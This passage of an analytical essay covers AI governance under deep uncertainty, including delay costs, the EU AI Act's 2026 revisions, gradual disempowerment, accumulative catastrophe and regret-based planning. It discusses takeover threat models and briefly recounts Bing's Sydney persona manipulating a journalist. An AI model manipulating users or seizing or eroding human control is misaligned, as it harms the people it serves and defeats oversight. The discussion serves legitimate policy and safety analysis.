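The other dispute concerns synthetic data, meaning text or images produced by AI models. Kolt and colleagues warn that training on it can make later models worse "in some circumstances", and cite papers on both sides. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models deteriorate when each generation learns from the output of the one before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) avoided this by adding the synthetic data to the original human data instead of replacing it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that synthetic data was central to the development of reasoning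 models such as DeepSeek's R1. This feedback loop can therefore amplify errors or skills, depending on the data developers use.

### What a delay costs

Kolt and colleagues argue that when a risk spreads exponentially, the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burdens of early action often just add up. The idea comes from Malcai and Shur-Ofry's 2021 paper on pandemic law, *Using Complexity to Calibrate Legal Response to Covid-19*. The United Kingdom had 13 confirmed cases of Covid-19 by 24 February 2020, 677 by 9 March and 12,647 by 23 March. Malcai and Shur-Ofry argue that closing the border on 24 February could have helped to stop the disease, but that closing it on 23 March would have made almost no difference, because the virus was already spreading throughout the country.

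Courts usually ask whether a restriction is proportionate to the harm it prevents, which favours mild measures while the harm is small. For exponential risks, Malcai and Shur-Ofry want courts to do the opposite and accept strict measures most readily at the start, when the least harm is visible. Epidemic modelling supports the case for acting early. *Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions* reports a simulation of Germany in which a late start raised the total cost of an epidemic, even when the government responded optimally from then on. The increase was largest for severe diseases.

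A small calculation shows what must be true for the argument to work for AI. Suppose a risk has a 0.1 probability of being real. If it is real, its harm starts at 1 and doubles every month, so the expected harm after n months is 0.1 × 2^n. A restriction would stop the growth but cause a loss of 5 a month.

| Months | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if nobody acts | 0.8 | 6.4 | 25.6 | 51.2 | 409.6 |
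| Total cost of restricting from the start | 15 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 60 |

Waiting starts to cost more than the restriction at month nine. Until then, opponents of the restriction can point out that it has cost more than the expected harm. By month twelve, waiting costs almost seven times as much as the restriction.

The best time to start restricting is month six, rather than the beginning or month nine. Each month, the regulator can compare the cost of a restriction, which is 5, with the expected harm that another month of growth would add. That added harm is 0.1 × 2^n between month n and month n + 1, and it first exceeds 5 at month six.

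The answer depends much more on the growth rate than on the probability:

| Probability that the risk is real | Time in which harm doubles | Month in which waiting becomes dearer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 month | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1 month | 9 |
| 0.01 | 1 month | 13 |
| 0.1 | 2 months | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6 months | 71 |

If harm really does double every month, dividing the probability by ten postpones the time to act by only four months. People who disagree widely about the probability should therefore still roughly agree on when to act, which is a good reason not to wait until the probability is settled.

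But nobody has measured how fast harm from AI grows, whereas daily case counts revealed the growth rate of Covid-19 within weeks. Kolt and colleagues' evidence of exponential growth concerns computing power, data and investment, which are inputs. LaForge and colleagues put the doubling time of training computation at about six months. If harm doubled as quickly, waiting would become the worse choice only after nearly six years, but harm might grow faster, more slowly or not at all.

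The case for acting early also depends on the harm continuing to grow. If the harm in the example levelled off at 256 after eight months, its expected value would never exceed 25.6, and a restriction from the start would have cost more than that by month six. The monthly cost of a restriction can also grow. Extra guardrails on one product may cost about the same every month, but a ban on a whole technology also forgoes benefits that might have grown. If the restriction's monthly cost started at 5 and doubled every month, it would always exceed the expected harm.

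Waiting can also be worthwhile because of what people learn while they wait. Take a planning period of 24 months. With no new information, the best plan is to restrict from month six, at an expected cost of 96.4: 6.4 in harm plus 18 months of restriction at 5 each. Suppose instead that the regulator will learn from a study at month six whether the risk is real. There is a 90% chance that it is not, in which case the regulator saves the whole 90 in restriction costs. The expected cost falls to 15.4, so the study is worth 81.

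An unreliable study could be worse than no study. Suppose the study detects a real risk only half the time, the regulator assumes there is no risk when the study finds none, and a missed risk is discovered at month twelve. The expected cost is then 215.5, more than twice the cost of restricting at month six without a study.

Malcai and Shur-Ofry think that policymakers may learn little by waiting in a pandemic, because ordinary early data reveal little about a process in which rare extreme events cause most of the harm. For AI, the value of waiting probably depends on the risk. A few months of use would reveal a lot about whether a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but very little about a catastrophe that has never happened.

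### The case for holding back

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued for restraint on similar grounds decades before the Santa Fe Institute opened. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he wrote that nobody possesses all the knowledge on which an economy depends. Much of that knowledge is about particular times and places, and only the people there have it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. A central planner would need all of these facts and could never collect them.

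Hayek's *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964) added that where a great many variables interact, a theory can predict the kind of pattern that will appear but not the particular events, because nobody can find out the values of all the variables. The El Farol model, for example, predicts average attendance but not next Thursday's. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek concluded that policymakers should work like gardeners, who provide the conditions for growth, rather than like craftsmen, who shape the product themselves.

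Advocates of "permissionless innovation" apply this reasoning to technology. Adam Thierer, whose 2014 book has that name, argues that people should be free by default to try out new technologies and business models, and that regulators should deal with problems as they arise unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. No regulator knows in advance which uses will prove valuable or which safeguards will work. People find out by trial and error, so a rule that stops the trials also keeps them from learning. In the worked example, the study at month six might be possible only if people can use the product until then.

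Hayek was less absolute than some who invoke him. In *The Road to Serfdom* he accepted bans on certain poisons and limits on working hours, provided that the benefits exceeded the costs. His argument that prices convey scattered knowledge, such as how scarce tin is, also fits some AI risks badly, because the price of an AI service need not reflect the damage it does to people who neither buy nor sell it. And a few companies hold some of the most important scattered knowledge, such as the results of internal safety tests, and may prefer not to share it. Kondor and colleagues' proposal to consult the people whom AI affects is in a way more faithful to Hayek, since it treats them as having knowledge that experts lack.

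Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar position through a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, though they call this their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main policy goal and to rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, as their general approach to catastrophic risks. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

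The Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sorts the measures Narayanan and Kapoor favour into four groups. The first protects democratic institutions and civil society, the second builds technical and political capacity for defence, the third would help whatever course AI takes, and the fourth assumes that people remain in control of AI. They consider nonproliferation, the attempt to stop powerful AI from spreading, infeasible and probably counterproductive.

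They developed the point in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Kolt and colleagues have a similar worry about foundation models, that when everything depends on one component, its failure affects everything. Complexity theory thus supports arguments both against central control and for early control.

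The second essay also contains three objections to extraordinary interventions, which the commentator Stephen Downes lists. Such interventions restrict activity because of anticipated harm, limit the liberty of actors not directly responsible for that harm, and bypass the normal process of government. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience requires many more actors to invest than nonproliferation does, and that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for it. That is a serious problem for their position, because a government that neither imposes early limits nor builds defences has done nothing to address the risk.

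Their argument is narrower than its slogan suggests. A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars recommend one another's work, notes that the argument does not extend to laws against the present harms of generative AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation. The argument also assumes that change will be slow. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual. In the worked example, the expected harm is still below 1 after three months, so until then it would be hard to tell a risk that doubles every month from one that hardly grows.

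### Irreversible harm and rules that lock in mistakes

Trial and error works when errors are small enough to survive and isolated enough to learn from. Waiting for demonstrated harm is a poor rule if a failure can spread through power, water and finance before anyone understands it, or can leave no survivors to learn from it. Thierer makes an exception for harm that is immediate, catastrophic and irreversible, so he disagrees with Kolt and colleagues less about the principle than about which AI risks fall under that exception. They have no agreed way to decide which risks do under deep uncertainty.

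Kriebel, Kim and Greenhalgh (2025), in *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, endorse the position of an international panel that reviewed the response to Covid-19 in 2021. The panel wanted health agencies to reverse their bias towards inaction and take precautions unless evidence showed they were unnecessary. But pandemics have killed people many times, and health agencies know roughly what a dangerous one looks like. Applying the rule to a danger with no precedent requires a further argument about which warnings deserve a response, because people can imagine almost any technology causing a catastrophe.

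Opponents of early action reply that rules can be hard to reverse too. Firms invest in complying with them, agencies hire staff to enforce them, and established companies may come to value a burden that keeps out competitors. Similarly, in Arthur's model of competing technologies, a late subsidy costs far more than an early one. LaForge and colleagues favour early action, but they also warn that policymakers may panic over a new AI function and regulate it in a way that locks in some of its more dangerous aspects.

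Companies may also evade fixed categories. In the working paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that they split up, relabel or redesign their systems to stay out of the stricter classes, so that compliance rises while the harm moves elsewhere. Paz argues from general principles and does not measure how often this happens. But a law that attaches extra duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation gives developers a reason to stop just below that amount.

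The strength of this reply depends on the kind of rule. A ban that creates a large agency is much harder to undo than an emergency limit that expires after six months unless the legislature renews it. *Applying a Precautionary Approach to Mobile Contact Tracing for COVID-19* concerns a case in which both acting and not acting could have had grave consequences, and it recommends giving weight to reversibility. For AI, this would favour temporary, narrow restrictions, mainly on systems whose failure could spread fast. The delay-cost argument supports such restrictions quite well, but it gives much less support to broad, permanent ones, whose costs may grow and whose mistakes may last.

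Reporting duties, incident records and independent testing are easy to reverse, and they produce the information that makes waiting worthwhile. Kolt and colleagues want policymakers to seek evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor want them to reduce uncertainty, so both should support such measures. They still disagree about whether to restrict a system while the results are pending. Robust planning methods, which compare policies across many possible futures, may help with that choice. *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* suggests dividing authority among several overlapping institutions so that governance does not depend on a single one. Whether this works better in practice is an empirical question.

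### How adaptable the EU AI Act has been

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, is among the most comprehensive AI laws and has already undergone a major revision. It bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Kolt and colleagues criticise its definition of systemic risk, which covers only "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects and so is poorly suited to dangers that nobody foresees.

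Kolt and colleagues also expected the Act itself to be difficult to amend, but found several easier ways to adapt it. The European Commission can alter certain provisions through delegated and implementing acts, while technical standards and a code of practice supply much of the detail. The Act does not specify what information would lead the Commission to add a use to the high-risk list. They see this as an advantage, because nobody can write a rule for every contingency.

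The standards turned out to be the weak point. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

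The Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply. This is how the Act stands in December 2026:

| Rules | Date from which they apply |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
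| Duty to disclose deepfakes and chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit checks | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The Union changed its law more easily than Kolt and colleagues expected, but its reasons for the longest delays had little to do with adaptive governance as they describe it. The law's recitals cite late standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These reasons concern how ready the regulators were and aren't evidence that high-risk systems had become less dangerous. The new bans, described in Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*,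 are a better example of learning because legislators added them in response to a harm that people could already see. Advocates of restraint also recommend waiting for visible harm before making rules.

Eight months from proposal to law is quick for the European Union, but whether it is quick enough depends on how fast the harm grows. A harm that doubles every six months would grow about two and a half times in eight months, and one that doubles every month would grow 256 times. Delegated acts can avoid a full legislative procedure, but they are not always fast. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the amended law gives the Commission until August 2027 to adopt the delegated acts that reduce overlap between the AI Act and existing product rules.

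The postponement could also leave more systems permanently outside the rules. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although separate provisions cover systems intended for public authorities. A company with a recruitment system therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027 and then leave the design alone.

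Opponents of early regulation can draw a different lesson from the same events. Legislators set duties in 2024 before anyone had worked out in detail how to meet them, and companies prepared for a date that moved at the last moment. The revision did keep a useful source of information, because providers must still register systems that fall within a high-risk area but that they have judged not to be high-risk. The Commission wanted to drop this duty, but legislators kept it, so authorities can look for companies that classify their products too leniently.

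The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. If the remaining standards are late again, the Union will have to either enforce duties that companies have no agreed way to meet or amend the Act a second time.

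## The view that AI danger arises from interactions

Most duties in the EU AI Act fall on whoever provides or uses a particular system or model. Some AI safety researchers think that such rules don't address a large part of the danger. They call an AI system aligned if it does what the people it serves want, and they argue that even if every system were aligned, the overall outcome could still be very bad. The harm would come from how AI systems, companies, states and people interact. The ten-trader market is a small example, since it crashed even though every stop-loss order did what its owner had asked.

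### Hendrycks and Woodside in 2022

In 2022 the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside used complex systems theory to argue that their field was too narrowly focused. Engineers once explained an accident as a chain of events with a root cause, but many industries now look for contributing factors, such as pressure to deliver quickly, a small safety budget or staff who have heard too many false alarms. Hendrycks and Woodside applied this approach to AI developers. They emphasised safety culture, an organisation's general attitude to safety, which the accident researcher Nancy Leveson considers the most important factor to fix.

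Hendrycks and Woodside also expected many of these factors to multiply together. Suppose a good outcome requires that a safety technique works, that the leading developer uses it and that its rivals use it too, with independent chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The overall chance is about 0.16. Perfecting the technique raises it only to 0.18, while doubling the rivals' figure to 0.4 raises it to about 0.32. They therefore wanted the field to work on many factors at once, including incentives and culture, even though nobody can trace a short causal path from better culture to the prevention of a particular catastrophe.

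Parts of their argument have dated. They wrote that most top AI researchers were unsympathetic to safety, but in 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google to speak openly about the risk of catastrophe. Their main lesson from complex systems, that "reductionism is not enough", was also too sweeping. Epidemiologists model an epidemic by breaking it down into contacts and infections and computing how these combine. The multiplication argument doesn't depend on that lesson, only on the plausible assumption that a safety technique achieves little if competition keeps developers from using it.

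### Alignment problems at every boundary

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, founded at Charles University in Prague in 2022, thinks in terms of "alignment interfaces", the boundaries between systems with different goals, such as an AI system and its developers, or an AI company and a government. The group expects problems at different boundaries to interact strongly, whereas researchers usually work on one boundary and assume that the problems at the others are separate. For example, developers might fully control an AI system that is very good at persuading people. If they used it in politics, they could change the government that was supposed to oversee them.

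It may also be unclear whose wishes an AI system should follow. In Filan's 2024 interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, the group's co-founder, discusses Sydney, the personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot and tried to convince a *New York Times* journalist to divorce his wife. Kulveit doesn't dispute that this was a failure, but he points out that Microsoft had told the model to be engaging and that the journalist probably wanted a good story, which he got. When instructions conflict and no rule determines which takes priority, almost any behaviour is aligned with someone's wishes.

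The group's most ambitious project concerns hierarchical agency, in which agents consist of smaller agents, as a company consists of its employees. Game theory describes relations between agents on the same level, such as two companies. Social choice theory describes how members' preferences combine into a group decision, but it has no easy way to express a company's wish for more loyal employees. Models of markets include influence in both directions between levels, but only through trades. Cults show why a better theory is hard to build. A cult's members want what the cult wants, so comparing their preferences with the cult's would reveal no problem.

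Kulveit thinks such a theory matters because a company or state could gradually move its thinking from human brains to AI while remaining the same organisation. It would then have less reason to treat people well. He hopes for a theory as useful as game theory, but said in 2024 that the group did not yet have one. Until it does, people can use hierarchical agency to notice problems but not to predict how serious they will become.

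### How people could gradually lose influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turn this concern into a causal argument. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to exert it. Kulveit and colleagues think this second source of influence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

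In the first step, AI replaces human labour. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to a competitor that moves faster by letting AI make decisions, so even reluctant managers feel pressure to hand over control. People who expect machines to take over a profession also have less reason to train for it, which speeds up the change.

Kulveit and colleagues use a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, to illustrate how wages could grow for a time and then collapse before machines can do every task. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a product requires ten different one-hour tasks, and that 100 hours of human labour and 450 hours of machine time are available. Machines are as fast as people at the tasks they can do.

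| Tasks machines can do | Products made | Pay for an hour of human work, in products |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 55 | 0.1 |

If machines can do at most eight tasks, some machine time is left over and human labour is scarce, so workers can claim nearly the whole product. If they can do nine, machine time runs short. Fifty-five people do the remaining task and the other 45 work alongside machines, where an hour of their labour is worth no more than an hour of machine time. Competition for jobs lowers everyone's pay to that level.

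More machines would restore high wages at this stage, because the last task would again be short of workers. Once machines can do all ten tasks, adding more no longer raises wages. If machine time then grew tenfold, output would rise to 460 products, but pay would stay at 0.1 and workers' share of output would be about 2 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment. People may live as well as before, or better if governments redistribute wealth, but they direct very little of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

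In the second step, states come to depend less on their citizens. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to educate people or listen to them. Automated police and armies would remove another check, since human soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments with states that rely on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

Filan raised Norway and Australia as counterexamples. Kulveit replied that such countries typically had decent institutions before they grew rich on resources. This explains why they are exceptions to the general pattern, but it weakens the comparison with AI, because today's democracies would also have their institutions before they grew rich on AI. However, oil replaces only tax revenue. Norway still needs people to staff its courts, ministries and army, and AI might replace them too.

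Culture goes through a similar change. Harmful ideologies have always needed living people to spread them, which limited how much damage they could do to their followers. If AI systems produce and pass on most stories, news and arguments, an ideology could spread however much it harmed its followers. People who get advice and companionship from AI would also have less influence over how their culture develops.

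Each loss then makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Some remedies shift the problem elsewhere. If a state supports people who have lost their jobs, it protects their income but gains power over them, and they lose the influence they had as taxpayers.

Mutual reinforcement can stop short of total loss. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence out of 100, and the political effects of each loss later cause another half as large. The losses are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and never exceed 20 in total. If each loss causes another that is 80 per cent as large, the total approaches 50. People lose practically all their influence only if the figure is 90 per cent or more. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate this percentage, but they argue that the incentives to adopt AI act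 on each part of society separately, so new losses could keep arriving even if the feedback between the parts were weak.

Their support for the steps varies a great deal:

| Step | Support that Kulveit and colleagues offer |
|---|---|
| AI replaces labour and wages collapse | A simplified economic model |
| Companies hand decisions to AI | Reasoning about competition |
| States need their citizens less and serve them less | History and the comparison with oil states |
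| Culture drifts away from human interests | Reasoning from theories of cultural evolution |
| Losses in one area cause losses in others | A diagram and historical examples |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents part of the scenario as a flowchart, from widespread use of AI through job losses to people who cannot afford to live. The flowchart shows the order of events, but not how fast they happen or how strongly each affects the next. Only the first step in the table is formal enough for a reader to change an assumption and calculate the result. Even a correct model of wages would not show that governments stop listening to voters.

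### Sudden and accumulative catastrophe

Gradual disempowerment could end with a flourishing economy that people no longer control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slow path to the collapse of civilisation instead. An existential catastrophe is one that kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the paper's decisive hypothesis, it happens through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI taking over. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

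Her illustration is set in 2040, when fabricated images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would end civilisation alone. But a country that has lost trust in its news and its government may handle a power failure badly, which reduces trust further.

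If Kasirzadeh is right, the usual division between social and existential risks from AI is misleading. Hinton, for instance, made this division when he said that his worries about existential risk differed from the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, work on disinformation or surveillance could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It doesn't follow that every social harm is a step towards collapse, and Kasirzadeh does not claim this.

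She applies the ideas of cascades and tipping points from systems analysis in words rather than mathematics. She notes that catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about sudden changes with gradual causes, would suit the subject but considers it too technical for her paper. She also does not specify where the critical thresholds lie. Many societies have recovered from unemployment, propaganda and war, so without thresholds it is hard to tell whether a series of AI-related harms is bringing collapse closer or is something societies usually survive.

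Gideon Futerman, who studies existential risk, makes the related argument that the whole field should study vulnerability in a connected world rather than a list of separate hazards. Suppose a cyberattack, a solar storm and a flood are each rated survivable on their own. In a country where water, food deliveries and hospitals all depend on one power grid, any one of these hazards could cut off all three services. Someone looking for vulnerabilities would start with the grid, and a backup supply would help whichever hazard struck. The approach is most useful when many hazards act through the same weakness, and less so when a hazard needs its own remedy, as a new virus needs a vaccine. Critics have asked its proponents for testable models.

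### Is the most powerful AI system what matters?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI as an existential risk, rejected the Prague group's approach in a comment on its founding announcement. He called the boundary between developers and a single AI "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal" than any other. He wrote that nobody had a workable plan for building a very capable AI that would not kill everyone, and that skill at politics or at running a laboratory would not help produce one. He suspected that people were turning to other boundaries because those problems looked easier.

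The reply on behalf of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group rested mainly on an expectation that AI will advance fairly continuously. In that case, AI will have changed politics and everyday life before any system can take over. The rest of the world combined will also remain stronger than the most powerful system, and will resist it. The reply added that aligning one AI with its developers is a poorly defined goal, because people disagree with one another and with themselves.

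Another participant objected that this reply combined separate assumptions. AI could advance slowly, for example, and still produce no system that is both harmless and clever enough to help with alignment research. The objection is fair, and the reply's case depends most on whether power stays divided. If several developers advanced at a similar pace, competition between them could produce results that none of them wanted, even if each developer's AI obeyed it, whereas if one system quickly became stronger than everyone else together, the outcome would depend almost entirely on its alignment.

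Yudkowsky's criticism is mostly about priorities and does not refute the central claim of gradual disempowerment. That claim is about what could happen even if developers learned to align every system, but it is no reason to neglect alignment. A powerful AI that ignored its instructions could cause a disaster long before institutions had time to drift.

### Could aligned AI repair institutions?

A more hopeful objection is that aligned AI could solve the remaining problems. Kulveit told Filan that much of the earlier work on AI safety had assumed something like this, in which the first really powerful AI would tell people how to solve everything else. In a more modest version, AI assistants would help citizens understand complicated laws, notice that they were losing influence, and negotiate agreements.

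Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this. They propose AI delegates that represent people's interests, along with better tools for forecasting and bargaining. But they doubt that aligning individual systems is sufficient, because institutions can drift away from people's interests even while every AI follows its instructions. Aligned AI would help a company lobby and a citizen object, but the company can probably afford more of it. They also argue that limiting AI means giving up valuable uses, which gives companies a reason to evade the limits and puts countries that adopt them at a disadvantage.

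These replies show only that aligned AI might fail to repair institutions. If AI assistants made it much easier to reach agreements and check that others were keeping them, they could weaken the competitive pressure that the whole argument depends on. Experiments with groups of AI agents can test parts of this idea. People would also have to use these assistants while companies and governments still needed their cooperation.

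### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for treating people as passive. He argues that the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas real societies also resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for protection against AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

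Resistance could change the outcome considerably. In the example of repeated losses, suppose each loss would cause another 1.1 times as large, but protests and new laws reduce that figure to 0.8. An initial loss of 10 points then leads to a total loss of 50 points, whereas without resistance the losses would continue until people had no influence left.

Jedlička overstates his case when he says that the two accounts contain only reinforcing feedback. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances at length and explain why they expect them to weaken. They also argue that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early. Jedlička's historical examples are mixed evidence, since he concedes that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. Still, a state would have to gain the ability to suppress protest before protest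 succeeded, and Kulveit and colleagues do not show that it would.

He also doubts that AI will spread evenly enough for disempowerment to be what Kulveit and colleagues call "global and permanent". The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, and some may protect workers better than others. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that countries that hold back may become poorer and weaker than those that don't. The strength of that pressure depends on how much a country loses by keeping people in charge, which may be little in a court or a school and a great deal in a war.

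## Planning that does not depend on a forecast

A sudden takeover by one powerful AI system and a slow loss of human influence would call for different policies, and nobody knows how likely either is. Some planners therefore look for policies that would work tolerably well in both cases. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, turned this idea into a method for long-term policy at RAND, an American research organisation. Analysts using the method ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests. They use a computer model to stress-test plans in many possible futures rather than to predict which future is coming.

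A set of essays from 1893 illustrates the trouble with forecasts. The American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate by electric transmission, and another expected three hours to be a long day's work. Readers in 1893 could not tell which prediction to believe, but with a plan that suited both, they would not have needed to choose.

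Lempert and Popper had come to the method in the early 1990s from separate problems, including climate change and the transition of Eastern Europe's communist economies. Both involved deep uncertainty, and the 2003 book also uses that term for cases where people disagree about how to value the results. Two governments could agree on everything AI will do and still disagree about how much growth to give up for safety. A policy that does well by both governments' standards would let them act without resolving that disagreement.

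### Robust decision making step by step

In robust decision making, the analyst lists candidate policies, runs each through many simulated futures and looks for the conditions under which it fails. The analyst revises the policies to cope with those conditions and runs them again. Decision-makers then compare the remaining policies, usually by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. A robust policy has low regret in a wide range of futures.

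Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this by asking whether economic growth in the twenty-first century would ruin the environment. Their system dynamics model divided the world into a rich North and a poor South. Two of the main unknowns were how fast economies would grow and how fast pollution per unit of output would fall without new policies. They used four measures of success. Some covered the whole world and others only the North, and some gave more weight to the environment.

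The study began with 16 fixed policies, each of which made pollution per unit of output fall faster by a set amount. A mild policy, which added one percentage point to the yearly rate in both regions, had little or no regret in three scenarios based on those of an environmental research group. An analyst who had tested only those three would have recommended it. But on a grid of 121 futures, judged by the global environmental measure, it failed badly wherever growth was faster than the fall in pollution. Some of those futures differed only slightly from the most pessimistic of the three scenarios. A crash programme did well in many of the futures where the mild policy failed, but it was an overreaction where the problem would have largely gone away without it. A computer search found that every one of the 16 policies failed badly on at least one measure in a wide range of futures.

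Lempert and colleagues then tried policies that change over time. One set a pollution target for 2010 and adjusted its measures every year to meet it. This policy looked robust at first, so they had the computer search for its worst case from 500 random starting points. In the worst case found, cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and governments that held to the target wrecked the Southern economy. A revised policy, the Safety Valve, relaxed the target whenever the yearly cost passed 1 per cent of a region's output. It did better, but another search found a future in which pollution grew unchecked under it and caused waves of deadly epidemics.

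That future depended on Southern leaders who cared nothing about their people's health. Lempert and colleagues thought that participants in a real exercise might dismiss it or change how the model represents leaders. They also noticed that even the best policy on the list did badly in that future, which is a reason to look for new ones, such as public health measures. They made no recommendations about the environment, because the model lacked detail and RAND colleagues had stood in for real interest groups. The exercise is therefore not evidence that governments which use the method make better decisions, though it does show how easily a fragile policy can look safe when it is tested against only a handful of scenarios.

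With thousands of runs, a list of failures is too long to be useful. In scenario discovery, an algorithm looks for a short description of the futures in which a policy fails. Suppose a policy on AI fails in 100 of 1,000 futures. The algorithm starts with all 1,000 and repeatedly removes a thin slice, such as the futures with the slowest progress, each time choosing the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures among the remaining futures. It might stop at a group of 120 futures in which progress is very fast and regulators take more than a year to react. If the policy fails in 90 of those 120, these two conditions are present in nine-tenths of its failures. Decision-makers can then discuss whether the conditions are plausible and what could be done about them.

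### A regret table for limits on AI

A small example shows how regret works. A government is considering three policies for developing powerful AI: no limit, a fixed limit, and a limit that starts loose but tightens if a warning sign appears. It compares them across three possible futures. The numbers are invented, with the payoff first and the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous | Maximum regret |
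|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8 (0) | 10 (0) | −20 (22) | 22 |
| Fixed limit | 5 (3) | 4 (6) | 2 (0) | 6 |
| Tightening limit | 7 (1) | 7 (3) | 0 (2) | 3 |

The best payoffs in the three futures are 8, 10 and 2. A policy's regret in each future is the best payoff in that future minus the policy's own, so the fixed limit has a regret of 10 − 4 = 6 if progress is fast and safe. Under the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in the 1950s, the government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the tightening limit, although it is not the best policy in any of the three futures.

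A government that cared only about the worst outcome would choose the fixed limit, because that option's payoff never falls below 2. Regret also includes the benefits a government gives up by being too careful.

The result depends on whether the warning sign appears in time. If it comes late, the tightening limit's payoff in the dangerous future falls below 0, and if the payoff falls below −4, the regret exceeds 6 and the fixed limit is the better choice. If the sign never comes, the payoff is −20, the same as with no limit. If the government knows how often the sign fails to appear, it can use the average payoff. With a failure rate of one in ten, the average payoff in the dangerous future is −2 and the average regret is 4, so the tightening limit is still better. The fixed limit is better if the failure rate is above one in five.

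A false alarm reduces the payoff in the safe future. If it only turned the tightening limit into a fixed one, the payoff would be 4 and the two policies would tie. The payoff could easily be lower, for example if companies had already built data centres they were no longer allowed to use. A more sensitive sign would give fewer late warnings but more false ones, and the payoffs in the table leave little margin for either error.

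Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules. A government that tightens its limit in response to a false alarm may therefore find it harder to do so when the danger is real. The table treats the decision as a single event, so it omits this effect on later decisions.

### Deciding in advance what a warning will trigger

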